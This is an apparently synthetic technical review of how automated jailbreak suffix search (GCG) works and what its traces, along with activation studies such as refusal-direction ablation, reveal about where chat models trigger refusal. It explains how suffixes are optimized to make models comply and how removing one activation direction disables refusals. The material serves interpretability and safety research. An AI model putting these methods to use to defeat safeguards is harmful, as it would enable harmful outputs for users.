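# What jailbreak search traces reveal about the internal triggers of refusal

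## Refusal, token positions and automated suffix search

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, usually with a sentence such as "I cannot help with that". Developers train large language models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request despite this training. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance as role-play or fiction. Since 2023, programs have also found them by search. The program appends a string to the request, changes the string token by token, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, is usually unreadable, and some suffixes also work on requests that were not used in the search.

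Every search can leave a record, called the search trace, of the gradients, the replacements tried and kept, the losses, and the final strings with their success rates. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, look for internal signals that they can remove to stop a model from refusing or insert to make it refuse. The best known is the refusal direction, a single direction in the model's activations. Both kinds of work bear on what triggers refusal, but they are hard to compare because a search operates on text while an intervention operates on vectors. Comparing them requires locating both within the prompt.

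### The layout of a chat prompt

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special control symbols. Even in a chat, the model only continues one sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library. Control tokens in that sequence mark where each message starts and ends, and whether it belongs to the system (standing directions, usually at the beginning), the user or the assistant. The chat template is the rule for placing these tokens, and it varies between models, even between two that share the same base.

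Take the request "Describe two benefits of going to college", one of the harmless instructions that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used as a contrast to harmful ones. In the template of the Qwen chat models, the prompt and the start of the reply look like this:

| Position | What stands there | Region |
|---|---|---|
| S | system text, then the control tokens that open the user's turn | system text |
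| I1 to I7 | Describe / two / benefits / of / going / to / college | instruction tokens |
| A1, A2, ... | nothing in this prompt; a suffix would go here | adversarial suffix |
| T1 | a marker that closes the user's turn | template tokens |
| T2 | a line break | template tokens |
| T3 | a marker that opens a new turn | template tokens |
| T4 | the word "assistant" | template tokens |
| T5 | a line break | template tokens |
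| R1 | the first token of the reply | response |

The table treats each word as one token, which tokenizers do not always do. Google's Gemma has the same five template slots, with "model" in place of "assistant", while Meta's Llama 2 has little more than a marker that closes the instruction.

Template tokens are identical in every conversation. T3 to T5 mark the start of the assistant's turn, and Hugging Face warns that without them a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A suffix is part of the user's message, so it sits between I7 and T1, and an ordinary user cannot write anything after T1. Somebody who runs the model directly can also prefill the reply, which means supplying its opening words, from R1 onwards.

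### The residual stream and causal attention

Inside the model, each position in the table has its own vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that training has assigned to the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it in two steps. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, Arditi and colleagues write the two steps as

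$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\left(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}\right), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, a fact on which Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, build their analysis. Each attention head (a layer has several) gives every available position a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in a transformed copy of each position's vector in proportion to its weight.

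After the last layer, the model turns the vector at T5 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and R1 comes from that distribution. So "college" can affect the first word of the reply only if attention carries information from I7 to T5, either directly or through T1 to T4.

The attention term in the equation runs from position 1 to position $i$, so it is "causal", meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. On entry to the first layer, each vector depends only on the token at its own position, which at I7 is "college", so adding a suffix does not change the vectors up to I7. If these vectors are unchanged on entry to a layer, they are also unchanged on leaving it, because nothing after I7 went into them. Appending any suffix to the college request therefore leaves the activations at S and at I1 to I7 unchanged in every layer.

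The same reasoning applies to earlier tokens. The activations at "Describe" cannot depend on whether the sentence later mentions college or a crime, and a model can represent the whole request only from I7 onwards. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, rely on this when they leave out of their analysis the system tokens, which have the same activations in every prompt.

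A suffix therefore cannot change what the model computes at the instruction tokens, only what it computes at the suffix's own positions and later. The suffix may add information to what the template tokens take in, and because attention weights sum to 1, any weight on the suffix leaves less for the request. Experiments are needed to measure how much each effect matters. This limit applies only to text after the request. A role-play story before the request, or a rewording of the request itself, can change the activations at the instruction tokens.

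### How studies score refusal

Refusal is a matter of degree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human ratings of model replies on a five-level scale: explicit refusal, indirect refusal (the reply seems to engage but steers away), partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The study counted the last three levels as harmful. Raters judged willingness, not accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as compliance. Few studies can afford human raters for every reply, and most use one of three cheaper scores.

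The cheapest needs no reply at all. Models tend to open their refusals in a few set ways, so the probabilities at T5 already show whether a refusal is likely. For each model family, Arditi and colleagues drew up a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that begin refusals (for Gemma only the token "I", as in "I cannot"), added up their probabilities $p_t$ and took the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

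A score above zero means the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. The score is practical for testing hundreds of interventions because computing it takes one forward pass.

A reply's first word is an imperfect sign of refusal because many replies begin with "I", including some that comply. Kumar and Ahuja compared refused requests with their successful jailbreak versions and found that both replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for a Llama 3.1 model and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma 2. In one case, the reply opened with a refusal, then complied under a "developer mode" heading that the prompt had asked for. In another, the prompt had requested a set of numbered literary pieces, and the "I" was a Roman numeral. Such cases cluster in a few types of jailbreak, so researchers can often anticipate them.

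Models that reason before they answer pose a more basic problem. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a format in which a marker that opens the reasoning comes directly after the template tokens. The first generated token is then part of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how the reasoning starts, not how the answer starts.

A second kind of score depends on whether the finished reply contains stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues used twelve, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. The method is fast and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of thirty phrases to sort about 215,000 replies without paying for calls to another model. The paper also reports that the method typically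 misclassifies replies that contain a refusal phrase but still comply, and refusals with unexpected wording.

Trained judges are language models fine-tuned or prompted to grade replies. Some return a yes or no. Ben-Tov and colleagues used one that gives a grade between 0 and 1, and counted 0.65 and above as a successful jailbreak, 0.35 and below as a failure, and anything in between as borderline.

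The three scores can differ on a single reply. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat says it is happy to help, then explains that the Earth is round. The reply contains no refusal phrase, so the phrase score records a non-refusal, and the judge records it as safe. But it opens with "I'm", whose first token is the one that counts towards refusal for that model family. Another of their examples begins "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then outlines what the user wanted, so the phrase score records a refusal and the judge records harm. Replies that open with "Sure" and then refuse were common enough that Ben-Tov and colleagues treated them as a separate group.

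Judges also disagree with people, though how much depends on the replies. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority on 88% of the pairs, and several open judges matched it on around 80%. One of these, the success check from the original suffix-search work, wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies. Judges did much worse in a study by Schwinn and colleagues, who collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. There, judges separated harmful from harmless replies little better than chance. One judge, tested on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.64 on suffix-search prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

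Part of the gap comes from selection. Schwinn and colleagues sent a reply to human raters only if another automatic judge had already flagged it as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their result applies to the harder replies that were left, and it doesn't imply that judges perform at chance on all replies. However, reported jailbreak successes come from these harder replies.

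Measured success also depends on whether a study counts every reply that isn't a refusal or only those that comply. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight graders sort the same 900 replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Depending on the grader, 38.4% to 61.4% of replies were not refusals, and 1.0% to 24.8% complied. On a second set of 900, one small grader found no compliance at all but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of replies, because most were refusals, which are easy to grade. Three small graders caused most of the spread by labeling compliant answers as evasion. Without them, the highest compliance rate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across four sets of replies. The prompts used wrappers such as fiction and past-tense phrasing, not searched suffixes, so the exact figures may not carry over to suffixes. Still, the non-refusal rate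 seems to vary much less between graders than the compliance rate, and the two are easy to confuse when a paper reports a single success rate.

### Automated suffix search since 2023

Early jailbreaks took human ingenuity and were brittle. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated search, now known as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to replace this manual work. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and alters only the suffix (the A positions in the table).

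Automated suffix search minimizes a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search targets such phrases because a model whose reply already starts with agreement will often go on to comply, as Ben-Tov and colleagues also describe.

Each round then has two stages. First, the program uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens to estimate how each possible replacement at each position would change the loss. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an embedding, while swapping tokens changes it in a discrete step. The program therefore uses them only to select candidate replacements. In the second stage, it runs the model on a number of these candidates, measures the actual loss for each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

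Zou and colleagues ran the search on many requests and two open models at once, and the resulting suffix also drew objectionable replies from the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A suffix's universality is the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds. Many later methods changed the objective, the prompt format or the search procedure, but Ben-Tov and colleagues still treated GCG as representative of the whole family in 2025. Most interpretability work on suffixes studies GCG strings.

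Two features of the loss limit what its trace can show about refusal. First, the loss and the first-token score both depend on the opening of the reply. Probabilities add up to 1, so a suffix that makes "Sure" very likely as the first token must make "I" unlikely. If a study finds that the search and the first-token score point to the same tokens, some of that agreement comes from the arithmetic. Second, the loss doesn't measure harm. Among replies that an automatic judge had flagged, Schwinn and colleagues found no clear link between how far an attack's optimisation had progressed and how harmful people rated the output. Search traces have other limits, most obviously that they contain no trials of changes to the request.

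### Three meanings of "influential"

Researchers who call a token influential may have any of three measurements in mind. Write $s$ for whatever score of refusal a study uses.

A token is influential in the gradient sense if a slight change to its embedding $e_i$ would change the score a lot, that is, if the derivative $\partial s / \partial e_i$ is large. One backward pass gives this derivative for every position. But the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to the actual prompt. If a model is so likely to refuse that such changes make no difference, the gradient can be close to zero even at a decisive word.

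Under the deletion meaning, a token is influential if the score changes a lot when the researcher removes it and runs the model again. Deletion is a form of ablation, which means removing part of the input or the network to see the effect. It measures the actual change in the score instead of estimating it. However, the shortened prompt is a different prompt. Without I7, the example reads "Describe two benefits of going to", which hardly anyone would send. Deletion can also miss redundant tokens. If either of two alarming words is enough for a refusal, deleting just one changes nothing, so both rank low.

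In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a second prompt, copies the residual stream vector at one position and layer, and substitutes it for the matching vector in the first run. If the score changes a lot, the position is influential at that layer. Suppose the second prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the copied vector comes from T5 in a middle layer. If the model now refuses to describe the benefits of college, the vector at T5 carried a signal that produces refusal, even though the token at T5 is a line break in both prompts.

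Deletion and patching can give different results for the line break without either being wrong. Deletion tests what a token adds to the prompt, and a line break that appears in every conversation adds nothing specific to the request. Patching tests the information that has accumulated at a position from everything before it. The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. A patch at "college" in an early layer can reach T5 through many later attention steps, while the same patch after the last attention step cannot affect R1.

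Gradients can also be used to estimate the effect of a patch instead of measuring it. Across 28,000 patches in a Llama 3.1 model, Kumar and Ahuja found a correlation of 0.809 between the estimated and measured effects, which is a fairly good match. The largest errors were in layer 3, the earliest they examined. However, the patches seem to be ones that the gradient estimate had ranked highest, and if so, the correlation is little help in judging how many effective patches the gradient missed. There is reason to expect a looser match in suffix search, because the input embeddings come before layer 3 and swapping a token is a cruder change than patching along one direction.

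For some pairs of experiments, the design partly determines in advance whether the three measurements select the same tokens and positions. A suffix search computes gradients only at the A positions, so its trace cannot single out a word of the request. Patching between two runs of the same request, one with a suffix and one without, cannot implicate I1 to I7, because the activations there are identical in both runs. Disagreement between two methods is informative about refusal when both could have picked a position but only one did, and agreement is informative when neither the loss nor the choice of positions made it inevitable.

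## What a suffix search records and which suffix tokens matter

None of the items in a GCG trace measures refusal directly. The trial replacements are stronger evidence about individual tokens than the gradients are, because they test how swapping a token changes the loss, while the gradients only predict it.

### How the search ranks replacements

The ranking method is older than attacks on chat models. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) traces it to HotFlip, a 2018 method that swapped tokens to make sentiment classifiers err, and AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that optimised a few "trigger" tokens attached to a prompt. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes how AutoPrompt used gradients to shortlist tokens and then measured the loss exactly, the same two stages as in GCG.

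The shortlist comes from a first-order approximation. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g_i = \partial L / \partial e_i$ the gradient of the loss $L$ at that position. The estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g_i$$

The formula treats the loss as linear, with the slope it has at the current prompt. For example, suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of the usual thousands, with $e_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, $g_i = (0.5, -0.2)$ and a current loss of 2.0. A candidate at $(-1, 1)$ would get an estimated change in loss of $-1.2$, and a candidate at $(0, 2)$ would get $-0.9$, so the search would rank $(-1, 1)$ higher. The search then runs the model on both. If the measured losses are 2.3 for $(-1, 1)$ and 1.6 for $(0, 2)$, the search keeps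 $(0, 2)$, because the higher-ranked candidate raised the loss instead of lowering it as estimated.

The term $e_{\text{old}} \cdot g_i$ is the same for every candidate at a position, so leaving it out doesn't change their order. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains how GCG does this. GCG represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1, which turns the embedding lookup into a matrix multiplication, and takes the gradient with respect to that row. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position the search can edit. The "gradients" in a trace are therefore mostly scores for tokens that are not in the prompt.

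These scores estimate how the loss would change if another token replaced the present one, so they do not measure what the present token contributes. Under the formula, replacing a token with itself changes the loss by zero, whether the token is vital or useless. A strongly negative score means that some other token looks better, so a large gradient can mark a position where the present token is a poor choice. A vital token can have a gradient close to zero, even if deleting it would raise the loss from 0.1 to 3. To measure the contribution of tokens already in a prompt, researchers use attribution methods such as integrated gradients.

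### How reliable the estimates are

*GlitchMiner* (2024) describes a search for tokens that models handle abnormally. It treats the accuracy of the first-order approximation as the core problem of gradient-guided replacement.

Cardoso and colleagues measured the problem on a task unrelated to jailbreaks, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen sparse autoencoder feature. Such a feature is one of many learned directions, often interpretable, into which a model's activations can be decomposed. Working with Gemma 2 2B, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated two batches of new replacements for each, one from the gradient estimate and one from the model's next-token probabilities. They then checked which replacements raised the activation.

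In the gradient batch, highly ranked tokens were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, but they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain because a few of them helped a great deal. In the other batch, many replacements that worked had middling or poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Anyone who used the gradients to decide which kinds of token matter would probably underrate punctuation.

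Chance also has a large effect on where a search ends. When Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 0.20 times the strongest activation in a reference dataset. A single trace records only one route to one string, so a token that appears in the final strings of many independent runs is better evidence than a token that appears once.

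The estimate might work better for a refusal-related loss than for a feature that responds to only a few words. But *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient guidance did not significantly outperform an unguided search at getting models to follow instructions planted in their input data, a task that doesn't involve refusal. If the same holds for jailbreaks, most of the progress in a trace comes from measuring many candidates, and the gradients alone are weak evidence of what the model responds to.

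### What the measured losses show

Each trial replacement compares two prompts that differ in only one token. If almost every replacement at a position raises the loss sharply, the current token there probably matters. The measured losses are therefore better evidence of a token's importance than the gradients, if the trace includes the losses of rejected candidates and not just each round's winner.

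This evidence is biased, though, because the candidates come from a shortlist of tokens that looked likely to lower the loss. The current token may therefore seem easier to replace than it would against a random sample. Each comparison also applies only to the suffix in that round. A token that lowered the loss early in the search can become redundant once its neighbours change, and GCG doesn't delete redundant tokens because it keeps the suffix length fixed.

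Written out, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target opening $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\left(y_j \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right)$$

where the prompt includes the request, the suffix and the template tokens. Refusal affects this loss only by competing with the target for probability, and the two can change at very different rates.

Suppose a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" as the first token from 0.0001 to 0.01, while the probability of a refusal opening falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The first term of the loss falls by 4.6, which would look like excellent progress in a trace. But the log-odds of refusal fall only from 4.6 to 2.9, and the model still refuses 19 times out of 20. The loss can also stay high when the model complies, because a reply that begins "The first step is" doesn't match the target.

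Loss levels are also hard to compare between models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), searches with the same settings ended with an average loss of 0.053 on Mistral 7B and 1.926 on Llama 3.1 8B, over 40 suffixes each. If these losses are averaged per target token, as is common, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 95% and 15% for each target token. Llama's higher loss may reflect stronger refusal training or a preference for other ways of starting a helpful reply, and these explanations can't be distinguished from the loss alone.

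A low loss also does not identify the mechanism behind it. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a jailbreak objective can be met in several ways, such as suppressing the refusal direction or drawing attention away from the request. An objective that targets one internal feature is more specific, and the strings it produces seem easier to interpret. Three raters judged how clearly such strings showed the pattern that a feature responds to, and GCG strings with higher activation tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). There is no comparable reason to expect a string optimised for "Sure, here is" to resemble whatever triggers refusal.

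### What the final strings leave out

The search never changes the request, so a trace cannot show whether a different wording would have made the suffix unnecessary. It also leaves out any effect of the suffix beyond the affirmative opening that the loss rewards. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested for such effects by prefilling the reply with an affirmative opening, so that the suffix no longer had to produce it. Many GCG suffixes still raised the success rate above that of a meaningless string of the same kind, so they must do something beyond what the search optimised for. Finding out what they do requires experiments on the model's internals.

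Published suffixes are also a selected sample. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 suffixes, each for a particular harmful request, and found one that worked on a wide range of requests in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They analyzed only that suffix, in that model, because they had difficulty finding others that worked broadly. A suffix that is unusually successful may also have an unusual mechanism. Ben-Tov and colleagues examined more than a thousand suffixes and found that most succeeded on at least 2% of harmful requests and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

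The largest such collection comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others, so keeping only the suffixes that worked on their own request would discard some effective ones.

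A suffix's success on a new request depends only weakly on how similar in meaning that request is to the suffix's original one. Ball and colleagues tested 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model, and similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Differences between individual requests and individual suffixes explained far more, so a success rate depends heavily on which requests a study tests. It also depends on the model. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, suffixes found on Mistral had a success rate of zero on Gemma.

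### Deletion studies of optimised prompts

A more direct way to find the important tokens in a finished string is to delete them one at a time. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, did this with GCG strings that were not jailbreaks. Their searches looked for garbled prompts that lead a model to continue in the same way as an ordinary prompt, such as a sentence from a children's story. For a prompt $p$, they defined the influence of token $i$ as

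$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\log P(d_k \mid p) - \log P(d_k \mid p_{-i})\right]$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are continuations that the model generates from the full prompt. The score is the average drop in the log-probability of those continuations when the token is missing. It is close to zero for a token that makes no difference.

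The study covered 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, including both base models (trained only to continue text) and models tuned to follow instructions. It also included a small model trained on children's stories, which used whole words as tokens. In general, the most influential token in a prompt had an outsized effect, and tokens far down the ranking had very little. In the base models, the top-ranked token was most often punctuation, and tokens at all lower ranks were most often nouns. In the instruction-tuned models, nouns were the most common at every rank.

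One of the ordinary prompts was "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." In its garbled counterpart, the final exclamation mark scored 14.04, and the next two tokens scored 2.55 and 0.70. A score of 14 means that deleting the mark makes a typical continuation about a million times less probable. The drop is so large because the figure covers a whole passage and because, without closing punctuation, the model is likely to finish the sentence before doing anything else. The ordinary prompt also depended mainly on one token, with its full stop scoring 17.82 and "Bob" 1.07, so this dependence is not specific to optimised strings.

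Selection also affects these results because the study dropped garbled prompts that imitated the original too poorly. It kept between 532 and 1,156 of the 1,200 prompts for each open model.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a stricter test. They took ten-token GCG prompts for the base model Pythia 6.9B and removed tokens for as long as the model still produced exactly the same continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts. About a fifth of all tokens were removable, but the last token almost never was. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the removed tokens but only 24.1% of those that stayed. Prompts for OLMo 7B Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model in the study, had an average of 0.4 removable tokens out of ten.

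The same study tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes for each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and these substitutes tended to be related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens, which the paper calls fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, even though deleting the original token would have changed the output. Some token has to occupy a filler's position, but its meaning hardly matters. Deletion alone would rank fillers as important without distinguishing them from tokens whose meaning matters.

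An earlier test suggested that most tokens matter. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This usually affected garbled prompts more than ordinary ones, and in several model families almost every token had some effect. The result went against their hypothesis that a few tokens drive the output and the rest can be ignored. But the test mostly left out the final position, where the later deletion studies found the largest effects, and an unknown-word marker may disrupt a prompt more than a deletion does.

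### Why a study of jailbreak suffixes found something different

In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) examined jailbreak suffixes for two Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna 7B, using 50 harmful requests. They scaled the embedding at each suffix position by a learned weight between 0 and 1, called a mask. They rated about 83% of suffix tokens as high-impact. In 30-token suffixes from the standard search, they could remove an average of 7.5% of the tokens, or roughly two, without a clear loss of effectiveness. The average ranged from 2.1% for Vicuna to 10.5% for the larger Llama model, and the most compressible suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18. Punctuation and function words tended to get lower weights than words with more meaning.

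These findings seem to conflict with the deletion study by Melamed and colleagues on whether a single token dominates or most tokens matter, and on how important punctuation is.

The findings on how many tokens matter conflict partly because they were measured differently. Melamed and colleagues compared the sizes of effects, while Mu and colleagues counted the tokens above a threshold, so both descriptions can fit the same string. In the example about Bob's picture, the second-ranked token has a small effect next to the exclamation mark, yet deleting it still makes a typical continuation about 13 times less probable. Both tokens could easily exceed a threshold for high impact. The 83% figure is close to the result for Pythia 6.9B, where about 80% of tokens could not be removed.

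The most convincing explanation for why punctuation matters is its final position. Prompts for base models end directly before the continuation, so a closing mark determines whether the model finishes a sentence or starts a new one. In a chat prompt, the template tokens T1 to T5 stand between the suffix and the reply and already mark the end of the user's message, so a full stop at the end of the suffix has less effect. This explanation fits what Rakotonirina and colleagues found in a single set of prompts, where the last token was nearly always essential, while punctuation and other non-linguistic tokens were over-represented among those they could remove. It also fits the fact that punctuation led the ranking only in base models.

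The tasks also differ in what counts as success. An imitation prompt has to reproduce the distribution of whole passages, or even one exact sentence, so any change in the output's wording counts as damage. A jailbreak suffix only has to make the model comply, so the output's wording can vary widely. We would therefore expect jailbreak suffixes to have more removable tokens, not fewer. The difference in task may explain the result for punctuation, but it doesn't explain the high share of important tokens.

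Some of that could come from how each study measured importance. A mask weight $m_i$ changes a token's input embedding from $e_i$ to $m_i e_i$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $m_i$ is $e_i \cdot g_i$. This term drops out when GCG ranks replacements, so a mask responds to the current token in a way that GCG's ranking does not. But scaling down an embedding leaves its position occupied, while deleting the token moves every later token forward. Mu and colleagues also learned the masks while the search was still running, whereas the deletion studies tested fixed strings. As the weight at one position fell, the search could change tokens elsewhere to compensate, so the finished suffix had adapted to the masks.

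Mu and colleagues padded the 30-token suffixes with exclamation marks, so some of the low-weight punctuation may be padding that the search never replaced. If so, its low weight is weak evidence about punctuation that a search selected.

None of these studies varied position, task or measure while holding the other two fixed, so their relative importance is uncertain. A cleaner test would delete each token from finished jailbreak suffixes, score refusal after each deletion, and compare punctuation at the end of the suffix with punctuation inside it. For now, the evidence suggests that most tokens in a jailbreak suffix seem to contribute something and a minority are removable. Results about punctuation from base models probably do not carry over to jailbreak suffixes.

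### Refusal signals during a search

If a trace included measurements from inside the model, researchers could see whether the refusal direction weakens steadily as the loss falls or suddenly near the end, and which token replacements cause the change. No published study appears to have tracked the refusal direction, or any other internal sign of refusal, through the steps of an ordinary suffix search.

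The closest study is *Snare* (2026), which tested a defence called TrapSuffix on three models. It tracked the loss, divided by its starting value, and a "traceability" score that indicates whether the defence has drawn a suffix towards patterns it planted. Neither measures refusal. The loss was lower in the defended models than in the undefended ones, even though the defence is supposed to make attacks harder. This is another reason not to treat a falling loss as a sign of weakening refusal.

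The internal evidence comes mostly from finished suffixes. Ball and colleagues, for example, compared activations for a request alone with activations for the same request plus a completed suffix. Such comparisons can show that an internal signal differs, but not when in the search the difference arose. Comparing the final suffix with a failed intermediate one would be useful because the two may differ by only a few tokens. If a trace stores the string kept after each round, a researcher would only need to run the model on those strings again to make this comparison.

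Another weakness of comparing a finished suffix with no suffix is that garbled text changes a model's activations whether or not it affects refusal. In a 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues paired garbled prompts with ordinary ones that led to similar output. Simple classifiers trained on the activations at the last token could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy. Setting the most distinctive activations to zero had about as large an effect on the ordinary prompts as on the garbled ones in most layers, so the garbled prompts did not especially depend on the activations that best identified them. A study of refusal needs a similar control, such as an equally garbled suffix that fails, before it can attribute an internal difference to the jailbreak.

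## Where models represent harm and where they represent refusal

To find out whether a suffix weakens refusal inside a model, most researchers use the refusal direction as their internal measure. Much of the later debate is about what that direction represents.

### The difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues started from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran a model on each one and recorded the residual stream at every template position $i$ and layer $l$. Then they averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other, a technique called difference in means:

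$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_{i,\,\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{i,\,\text{harmless}}^{(l)}$$

Features that both groups share on average, such as being a short instruction in English, cancel out, and features that differ remain in the vector. Harm remains, and so does the coming refusal, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones. Accidental differences in topic or wording also remain.

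The subtraction gives one vector per position and layer, so a model with five template tokens and 32 layers has 160 candidates. The study tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does, and nothing in how it was constructed separates refusal from harm.

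Write $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$ for the vector scaled to length 1. Addition and removal change an activation $x$ as follows:

$$x_{\text{added}} = x + r, \qquad x_{\text{removed}} = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Arditi and colleagues added the vector only at the layer it came from, but removed it at every layer so that no later layer could write it back. They made both changes at all token positions.

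Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. At T5, two harmful prompts have the activations $(5, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, and two harmless ones have $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, and their difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful prompt at $(5, 4)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.2$ along $\hat{r}$, and subtracting $6.2\,\hat{r}$ moves it to $(1.28, -0.96)$. The harmless prompt at $(2, 0)$ has a component of 1.2, and subtracting $1.2\,\hat{r}$ moves it to the same point, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two. Adding $r$ to the original harmless activation moves it from $(2, 0)$ to $(5, 4)$, where the harmful one was.

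Real prompts differ in many other ways that removing the direction does not change. Removal also sets the component along that direction to zero for every prompt, whereas the harmless prompts in the example average 1.4. Removing the direction may therefore put the model in a state that ordinary harmless prompts never produce.

The study covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing one direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This stated reason suggests that the direction might represent a judgement of harm as well as refusal.

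Removing the direction was much less effective when Llama 2 7B had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. On a second benchmark, the model with the direction removed gave harmful replies to 22.6% of requests with this prompt and 79.9% with no system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the rates were similar with and without a system prompt. Some of Llama 2's refusals evidently didn't depend on the direction. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines didn't fully explain the result.

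### Harm at the last instruction token, refusal at the last template token

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying harmful prompts that models accepted and harmless prompts that they refused. They started from the finding that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. The model has already received the whole request at the last instruction token (I7 in the college example), so some of what produces refusal must happen later. They therefore compared the activations at I7 with those at the last template token, T5.

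The researchers sorted instructions without jailbreak wording into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They used the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered as reference groups. At each position and layer, they found the centre of each reference group's activations and checked which centre the activations of the other two groups were closer to.

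| Group | Closer reference group at I7 | Closer reference group at T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | harmful and refused | harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | harmless and answered | harmful and refused |

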